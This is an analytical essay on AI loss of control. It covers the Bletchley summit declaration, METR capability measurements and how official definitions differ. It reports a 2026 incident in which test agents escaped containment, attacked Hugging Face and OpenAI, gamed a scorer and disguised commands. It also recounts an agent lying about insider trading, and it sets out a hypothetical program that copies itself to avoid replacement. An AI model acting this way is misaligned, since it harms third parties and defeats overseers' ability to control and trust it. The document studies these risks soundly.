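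Stuart Armstrong unintentionally offered a better defence of the final wording. He had helped to write *Corrigibility* at Oxford and had since founded the company Aligned AI. In the same collection of reactions, he argued that an AI system likely to act against its users' interests is unusable, and that today's harms are "a preview of the long-term risks". On this view, it makes sense to write about alignment in general, because the program that orders the wrong cheese and the one that resists replacement have the same underlying defect. Armstrong's company depended on people believing this. The argument also does not address Bostrom's worry that a scheming system would try to hide its fault, whereas a merely faulty one may be unable to.

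The declaration was vague enough that people read it very differently on the day. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought it focused more on distant risks from artificial general intelligence than on urgent ones such as deepfakes and biased output. Faisal came to nearly the opposite conclusion about its emphasis. City AM's *AI* reported that some technology experts had called it "doom mongering". Meyer, by contrast, saw an acknowledgement of present harms rather than "more arcane fears" about a rogue machine.

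Some readers did not notice the control problem. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at Bath, listed the declaration's areas of concern as disinformation, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Clifford, the prime minister's representative, did not mention control when he summarised the declaration for MPs. His example of a catastrophic risk was a terrorist building a biological weapon, and he went on to societal harms. These omissions suggest that the phrase had become easy to miss.

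Mowshowitz remarked that such declarations exist to "paper over differences", which he meant partly as praise because doing so takes some agreement. Meyer called the text a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals". Vague wording can be useful if it lets doubters sign now and argue about the meaning later, but it can also leave the two sides agreeing on nothing except the wording.

Stronger wording would not have obliged anyone to act, since the declaration was, as Clifford told MPs, "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, was more troubled by the verb "encourage", which the governments used when they asked companies to be open about dangerous capabilities. He took it as a sign that they were staying with voluntary regulation, whereas a recent American executive order had imposed binding requirements. For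 anyone hoping to restrain a company, whether the rules are binding matters far more than the choice between "dangerous" and "harmful".

The edit also did not change what Britain looked for. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post was delighted that the new institute's plans explicitly mentioned tests for deception and self-replication, the behaviour the draft described, although nobody had yet shown a model deceiving its trainers in the way Bostrom feared. The edit had more effect on what people could fairly claim about other countries. An official in Nairobi or Brasília could point out that their government had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm and of problems with control, but had not accepted that an AI system might try to gain power. Britain had published that idea for the summit only in a paper it described as not being government policy.

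Clifford valued the text for its timing. He thought that in late 2023 China felt well behind in AI and so had a reason to talk. By the time of the interview a few months later, Chinese confidence had recovered, and he was unsure that Britain would have got "even that" if the summit had taken place in May. He hoped that having something in writing, even if it was small, would anchor later discussions. This is a good argument for accepting weak wording when the alternative is none, but it is weakened by the lack of evidence that anybody threatened not to sign.

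## The loss of control roundtable and how its claims have aged

On the day 28 governments agreed a declaration that does not contain the word "existential", participants in one of the summit's roundtables discussed whether AI could become an existential threat. The UK government's published summary of the discussion uses the word twice and, unlike the declaration, raises the possibility of a pause in parts of AI development.

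Josephine Teo's roundtable concluded that the systems of 2023 were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and had little ability to act in the real world. It added that later models would probably improve in all three respects and that, without adequate supervision, they might consider actions their developers neither expected nor intended.

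The roundtable's conclusions are undecided on existential risk. They state that existing models posed none, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But there was too little evidence to rule out that a future system could pose an existential threat if it was misaligned, misused or badly controlled. The conclusions add that governments might therefore want greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", while safety research continued.

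None of this was British policy, and the conclusions don't show whether most participants favoured considering a pause or only one person mentioned it. Still, the three reasons for reassurance are specific enough to check against what AI systems have done since.

### Prompting

People still start nearly all the work that AI systems do. METR, an independent testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

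The roundtable's first claim still holds in a literal sense, but it is less reassuring than it was. In 2023 a person typically typed a question and got an answer. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can do hours of work after a single instruction, and nobody needs to read each step.

### Planning over time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR puts GPT-4, one of the best models available during the summit, at about four minutes. The table has later figures from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a copy of METR's data as of October 2026, with 95% confidence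 intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The 50% horizon grew about 180-fold in just under three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four to five months. This is fairly close to the 131-day doubling time that METR (2026) calculated for models since 2023.

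METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where k measures how steeply success falls. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons in the table give a k of about 0.6. On a task that takes a person an hour, the curve then gives Opus 4.6 about an 80% chance of success. The equivalent for GPT-4 is about 10%, so "generally fail" was a fair description in 2023. The same curve implies that Opus 4.6 would still fail about one five-minute task in 20, which is a lot for a system that nobody is checking.

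The numbers are less exact than they look. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 11 times the lower end. Its 50% horizon is twice that of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons are almost the same, so most of the apparent progress was in tasks that Opus 4.6 completes only some of the time.

Two outside analyses found that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make an individual horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for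 AI. A model that goes from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth after GPT-4 less impressive and the growth of 2025 and 2026 more impressive.

People also misread the horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people METR timed knew little about the projects beforehand, so an experienced employee would often be faster. In May 2026 METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

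METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that growth was still exponential but that models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. They did rate recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

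Results from real work are also lower. In its November update *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the agents it uses internally completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's measure badly overstates what agents can do outside tests, and that the gap is growing.

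Naam is mainly criticising forecasts of superintelligence, and he has a point there, but his objection is a weaker defence of the roundtable's claim. Agents at OpenAI still fail most tasks that would take a person half a day or more, but they now complete almost half of the shorter ones, and their success rate doubled in seven months. By late 2026 it was no longer safe to assume that an AI system would go off track before it accomplished anything.

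### Acting in the world

The claim that AI systems could do little in the real world has aged worst, if the real world includes other organizations' computer systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI explained what happened in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. They published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

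OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions.

On 8 July one agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a message where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 had joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started. Axios reported "thousands" of collaborating agents in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), but the investigators' lower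 figure comes from the messages.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, copied a limited amount of private data, and obtained passwords and other credentials. On the way there, one agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. Agents went on to attack OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to OpenAI, its customers' data and its products were not affected.

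The agents also needed little further prompting from people. One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed some of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead as though it had permission.

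### What the investigators found about motive

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But after reading about ExploitGym online, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got each answer and reject it if they had cheated. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

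The agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate. In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another, though only in small trials. Greenblatt (2026) added in a short summary that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people and were trying to fool a scoring program. That is reassuring, but a system that can falsify its records to fool a program could also mislead a person who relies on them.

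OpenAI partly blamed its training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files and test the system's limits became more common, and the training rewarded some of them. Agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks discussed on the board during the attack, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

This looks partly like Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. A narrow goal was enough to make them seek power, though they had not started with any wish for it. But the agents did not all behave alike, as the agents of a single superintelligent planner would. Some got in each other's way. Others read the board, decided the activity was unethical and left, and at least one tried to disrupt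 the transfer of private data.

The incident looks less like the treacherous turn, because the agents did not wait until they were strong enough to win before misbehaving. One agent left a first message for others on 12 May, during training. In late May an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The people who dealt with a security problem in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs. Carlsmith had expected warnings of this kind, from systems that sought power too early or too clumsily.

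The investigators acknowledged limits to their work. OpenAI decided which dates they could study, and nearly all the evidence they saw came from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier training or the later attack on OpenAI. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators wrote that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. METR accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models.

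### How it ended

People eventually stopped the agents, but less promptly than a summary might suggest. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators did not know, and the attack on Hugging Face then wound down. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, began stopping the remaining test runs, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

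OpenAI (2026) reported that the protections in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It also estimated that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had studied this attack while improving its monitors, so the monitors may be less effective against a different one.

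It was not the only incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The count includes both serious and minor cases, and companies that report their incidents will add more to it than those that don't. METR therefore wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones.

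### Whether this was loss of control

OpenAI's answer is roughly "not yet". It wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control", and called the attack a "warning shot" that showed such incidents were possible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says the company considered the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. The mildest reading came earlier, in July, when Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models were only trying to solve the problem they had been given. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

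Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took a graver view in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would not escape their test environments.

OpenAI and Cotra agree on more than it seems, since a warning shot is by definition not the disaster itself. It is harder to say whether the incident was already a small case of loss of control. In 2023 the Government Office for Science described an autonomous model that escapes human oversight and does harm, and these agents did both. The government's discussion paper described systems that actively seek influence and reduce human control. That fits less well, because the agents reduced human control as a by-product of trying to pass a test. The incident was nowhere near Bostrom's existential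 catastrophe, since OpenAI shut the agents down and Hugging Face survived.

It seems fair to call the incident a temporary loss of control by one company over some of its agents. For 11 days in July, OpenAI did not know what they were doing, and when it found out it could still stop them. The agents' lack of malice does not change this, since Bostrom's machine that tries to please its sponsor has no malice either. The incident was recoverable because the agents ran on computers OpenAI could switch off, and OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying its own model to a computer OpenAI could not switch off.

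This affects another of the roundtable's conclusions, that it was unclear whether anyone could build systems that would substantially evade human oversight. That question is no longer purely theoretical, although the evasion ended after 11 days and happened with most safeguards missing. The roundtable also recommended that developers test models rigorously in secure environments. The attack arose from such a test, in an environment that was not secure enough.

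The agents at OpenAI are an example of active loss of control. The roundtable also worried about passive loss of control, and wanted society to avoid overreliance by working out which decisions nobody should hand to an AI system. OpenAI's November update gives a hint of how hard that could be. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This is not loss of control, because the researchers could still work without the agents, but a team that had given up 40% of its staff to keep them would find it harder to go back to working without them.

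### From a possible pause to pacing

When the roundtable's conclusions mentioned a pause in 2023, no leading company had stopped training its best models in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter that spring. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said this had caused significant costs and delays.

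OpenAI's pause applied to "some aspects" of development, as the roundtable had imagined. But it came after the harm, and OpenAI alone decided when to stop and resume. The roundtable had thought that governments might need new incentives and powers, and that a pause would work only if governments could prevent "bad actors" from getting around it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading companies worldwide. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it. The companies were now asking for nearly what the 2023 letter had asked of them, but without its threat of a government moratorium if they refused. As in the example of the two shopkeepers, each company has a reason to wait for the others, and a voluntary agreement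 doesn't remove it.

An agreement would also need a way to tell how fast each company is moving. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He published OpenAI's figures, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, hoped the industry could agree on common limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the idea but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and is hard to compare between companies.

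Mowshowitz's first objection is serious. He reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet by METR's measure, the length of task a model could complete half the time rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to almost six hours for GPT-5.2. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, including the growing ability to plan that had concerned the roundtable. Such a limit might work better in future, since pretraining has started to improve again.

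By the end of November 2026 the limits were still a proposal. Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that the companies were planning some joint guardrails and that senators were calling for action on AI. OpenAI had meanwhile released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

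## How later reports, codes and laws defined loss of control

Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 depends on which definition one uses. The British government made loss of control a category for the 2023 Bletchley summit without explaining how it might happen, and 28 countries then agreed a declaration that avoided the phrase. Over the next three years, a testing institute, a panel of scientists, a European code and the California legislature defined it differently because they needed the definition for different purposes.

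### What the institute could test

The British government first described the new AI Safety Institute's work in its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which repeated Sunak's warning that humanity could lose control of AI completely. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a longer paper presented to Parliament in November 2023, made loss of control one of four priorities for early testing. It described the risk as a situation in which "human overseers are no longer capable of effectively constraining the system's behaviour".

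This definition describes a much smaller event than Sunak's, since the overseers could be a few engineers at one company. The loss of control need not be permanent or harm anyone, although elsewhere in the paper the government mentioned experts who feared catastrophic and permanent consequences. The institute would look for the ability to deceive operators, replicate without help and adapt when people try to intervene, and it might also track whether AI systems could help build more powerful ones. All of these abilities fall under active loss of control.

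By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) was calling this area "autonomous systems". It even gave that name to one of the three risk areas in the government's discussion paper, which had called it loss of control. The new label refers to a kind of system instead of an outcome, which suits testers, because they can test an autonomous system but can only guess at the outcome. The older phrase survived in the institute's description of three demonstrations at Bletchley:

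- METR told an agent to steal a student's login details. It planned the attack, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up the email account or the fake website.
- Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had an agent manage a fictional company's shares. Under pressure to save the company, it traded on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time, and it often lied to its manager about this.
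- Redwood Research had a weaker model check code in which a stronger model had deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The weaker model missed about half of them.

These demonstrations concerned abilities and weaknesses that could contribute to a loss of control, but nobody lost control of an AI system in them. METR's agent was following a person's instructions, and the institute warned that the insider trading was a single example in a simulated setting. The institute has since mostly treated loss of control in terms of such abilities and weaknesses.

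### How the scientists changed the threshold

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first version of the "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, separated loss of control from extinction. It said that even an irreversible loss of control of some systems was "not necessarily catastrophic", and noted that the extinction statement of May 2023 did not explicitly refer to loss of control.

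The full *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 defined loss of control scenarios as ones where AI systems are "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining it, in the wording that Barrett and colleagues quote. The report explained that this need not be a disaster, just as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also counted deliberate loss of control, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had covered only "unintended" issues of control. One motivated person could tell a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, and some AI researchers believe that humanity should give way to superior machines.

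In February 2026, the scientists changed the last part of the definition to "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The old wording depends on what people know, while the new wording depends on what it would take to recover. Suppose a program locks the shopkeeper out of his accounts at midnight and he has no idea what to do. He has arguably lost control under the 2025 definition until the software company answers the phone, but not under the 2026 one. If the program had instead copied itself to a million phones, there would be a clear path to regaining control by wiping every phone, but it would be extremely expensive. That case fits the new definition better than the old one.

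*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" to plan emergency responses. It also interprets the definition as covering only catastrophic and existential risks, although the wording does not mention harm. A program that only displayed the time would meet the definition if nobody could delete it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also narrowed the subject by covering only the active form in its section on loss of control. A footnote refers readers interested in the passive form to a section on human autonomy, which contains some of the best evidence on it. Someone who reads only the loss of control section would miss this evidence. In one study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct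 a mistaken AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort. These effects on individuals are small and fall far short of a society that cannot take decisions back from AI.

The report assesses the risk of active loss of control by whether a system has the necessary abilities, whether it would use them against people's intentions, and how much damage it could do where it is deployed. The potential damage depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. In February 2026 the scientists judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control, and that they posed no immediate risk of it.

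The first judgement was soon outdated, as OpenAI's agents showed that July. The second is easier to defend because the definition sets such a high threshold. OpenAI regained control by stopping its test runs, which was expensive but not extremely costly by the standard of a global emergency. Under this definition, it can be true that nobody has lost control of AI even after several agents have escaped.

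The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that experts from several countries drew up in 2025, defined loss of control in almost the same words as that year's scientific report but gave AGI as its example of a system that might escape control. The next edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still gives loss of control its own part in the chapter on assessing risks.

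### Europe's code and California's law

The Bletchley Declaration's softened wording entered European law through the EU's AI Act of 2024. A recital, one of the passages that explain the law's purpose, repeats the phrase "unintended issues of control" in a list of risks that international approaches had identified. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies deal with such issues. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

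The experts define loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Soares and his co-authors wanted a corrigible machine to leave people roughly these abilities. The experts' list of possible causes includes self-improvement, resistance to changes in a system's goals, and power-seeking, which closely match three of the five intermediate goals that Bostrom expected almost any intelligent agent to have. The argument that had disappeared from the Declaration therefore returned, but as a list of things for companies to check, without Bostrom's reasons for expecting them.

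The word "reliably" sets a low threshold, since operators cannot reliably direct a model that fails to follow their instructions one time in 50. The loss does not have to be permanent. Companies that sign the code must assess this risk for each of their most powerful models, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if not. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

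Every signatory has to examine four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation. Early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category. The drafters reasoned that the companies building products on a model should be responsible for these harms, because the model's developer cannot know all the ways people will use it. The British government had used a similar argument in 2023 when it left bias to other forums but kept loss of control on the summit's agenda.

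California's legislators put harm at the centre. In the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which became law that September, they named "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk, which is close to the scope paper's pair of misuse and loss of control. They never defined loss of control, but they used the idea in two places:

- A **catastrophic risk** includes the danger that a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
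- A **critical safety incident** includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

The law also covers some dangers that arise before a model's release. The largest developers must assess the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight, and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

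A law that penalises companies for failing to report incidents needs a test that both companies and courts can apply, and an injury is easier to establish than a lack of control. But near misses mostly go unreported as a result. The attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody as far as is known, would not have counted as loss of control under the law. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

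A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 used a much broader definition, which included any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). This would cover a bank's chatbot that gives out recipes. In China, a national standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to take control from people. The framework is guidance, not law.

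The table compares the definitions that official bodies had adopted or commissioned by 2026.

| Text | Who loses control of what | Must it be permanent? | Must the system act on its own? | Harm required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Overseers, of an advanced system | No | In practice, yes | None | The institute tests models but cannot stop a release |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Everyone, of one or more general-purpose systems | There must be no clear way back | No | None | Nothing |
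| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone, of one or more general-purpose systems | Recovery must be impossible or extremely costly | Yes, in the section on loss of control | None | Nothing |
| EU code, 2025 | Humans, of a model | No | Not necessarily | None | Signatories assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents |
| California's law, 2025 | The developer or user, of a frontier model | No | Yes, for "evading" control | Death or injury, or damage over $1 billion | Developers report incidents, and the largest publish safety plans |

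The second column affects whether it counts as loss of control when criminals steal a model and run it themselves. The developer no longer controls the model, but the criminals do, so it is not outside "anyone's" control and the scientists would call this misuse. California's law does not say whether a theft counts as a loss of control, though it separately requires a report if stolen model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) lead to death or injury.

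### What researchers thought was missing

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research thought these differences were dangerous because, without an agreed definition, officials may raise the alarm over trivial failures or miss early signs of serious ones. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they looked at how other industries define the term, but this did not help. In aviation, it refers to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, in the car industry to a skid, and in cybersecurity to someone getting hold of personal data. According to Apollo Research's summary of the playbook, some AI definitions seem to include failures that already happen, while others seem to require superintelligence.

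They proposed degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed them on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. This produced three groups:

1. **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
2. **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
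3. **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

This improves on a yes-or-no definition because a government can prepare for the second group without agreeing about the third. The axes are less helpful than they look, though, because the researchers used economic cost as a stand-in for both, which makes it hard to place an event that is permanent but does little economic damage. They also left out gradual disempowerment because it was too uncertain, so the top of the scale has no obvious place for a future in which people survive but never govern themselves again. Bostrom would have counted such a future as an existential catastrophe.

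Their practical advice does not depend on the scale. Since nobody knows exactly which abilities or tendencies make a system dangerous, they recommended controlling where people use it, what it can access and what it has permission to do. For the shopkeeper, this would mean asking whether an ordering program needs access to his email or a payment card without a limit. They expected growing pressure to grant such access, and thought society would probably face a serious threat eventually. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction.

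The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses a scale. At Level 5, the highest, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually as models gain influence over social and economic decisions, a process that a scale describes better than a single threshold.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, objected that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. They defined it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and to achieve them reliably. They saw control over other things as only a means to that ability. In their example, a farmer who can't cook stays hungry however good his harvest is.

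On their account, staying in control has four requirements. In the shopkeeper's case, he must be able to decide what he wants to sell and to change his mind. He needs a working loop of information, decision and action, so that he notices when the brie runs out, decides to buy more and can place the order. He needs enough capacity to deal with disruptions, such as a supplier's strike. And the program's goals have to be close enough to his own. If nobody in the shop can order by hand any more, the second and third requirements are at risk, even though the program has always followed his instructions.

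This definition explains passive loss of control better than any of the official ones. It also shows that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption alone is enough. But the definition is broad. A flood can also stop the shopkeeper from achieving his goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible. To identify what is new about AI, the definition would need another criterion, such as how many people are affected or whether they can recover.

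Barrett and colleagues started from safety engineering, where control has a more exact meaning. Engineers set limits on how a system operates, such as a boiler's maximum pressure, and a person or device keeps the system within them. Control is lost when the system leaves those limits. Analysts first list the outcomes they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of who controls what and look for ways the control could fail. This can reveal dangers that arise even when every part works as designed, which was also Critch's worry about companies.

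They also identified a disagreement across the official texts. Some researchers treat losing control of an AI system as a harm in itself. More commonly, people treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, as California does. So far the method covers only simple arrangements, not groups of agents or systems that modify themselves. It would need considerable work to handle 1,200 agents that share a message board.

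### An agent that escapes for two days

Suppose the shopkeeper's ordering program runs on one of the most advanced models, and the model's developer is subject to California's law and has signed the European code. On Friday night the program reads an email about replacing it. It rents a server with the shop's card, copies itself and the model's weights there, and keeps ordering cheese. The developer notices the transfer on Saturday but does not trace the server until Sunday evening, when the hosting company deletes the copy. The incident costs $20,000 and injures nobody.

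| Whose definition | Is it loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Probably | For two days, overseers could not constrain the copy |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Perhaps, until Sunday | Then the developer found a clear path to regaining control |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Recovery was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| EU code | Yes | Nobody could reliably shut the model down |
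| California's law | Not one it covers | Nobody died or suffered an injury |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | The program went beyond its intended scope |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, the lowest degree | The harm was small and fairly easy to contain |
| Chin and colleagues | For the shopkeeper and the developer, in part | Each briefly failed to achieve a goal, but humanity lost nothing |
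| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | The weights left the servers on which the developer had to keep them |

This disagreement affects which incidents are reported and counted. The European code treats a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning of it. The AI Office in Brussels would therefore hear about the program by Thursday. California officials might never hear about it, unless the program had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the scientists counted cases of loss of control for their next report, they would not include this one.

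If the program had spread to thousands of servers, shut down hospitals and cost $50 billion to remove, every text in the table would cover it in some form. The definitions differ mainly on small, recoverable escapes, the only kind seen so far, so the European threshold seems the most useful for learning from incidents. The 2026 report's threshold suits emergency planning, but the absence of such emergencies is not evidence that companies have their systems under control.

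In the passive case, the shopkeeper can switch the program off but would then have empty shelves. The European code's definition does not clearly apply, because he can still direct, modify and shut down the model. California's law does not cover this case either. The 2025 report and Chin and colleagues describe his problem best, but neither text creates a duty for anyone.

### The later summits and the institute's new name

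In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU restored much of what the Bletchley Declaration had left out. They recognised that severe risks could come from a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not join this statement. That makes it a little more likely that the Bletchley Declaration left this material out to secure China's signature. But governments had also had six more months to discuss the subject, so China's absence does not establish who objected to the earlier wording.

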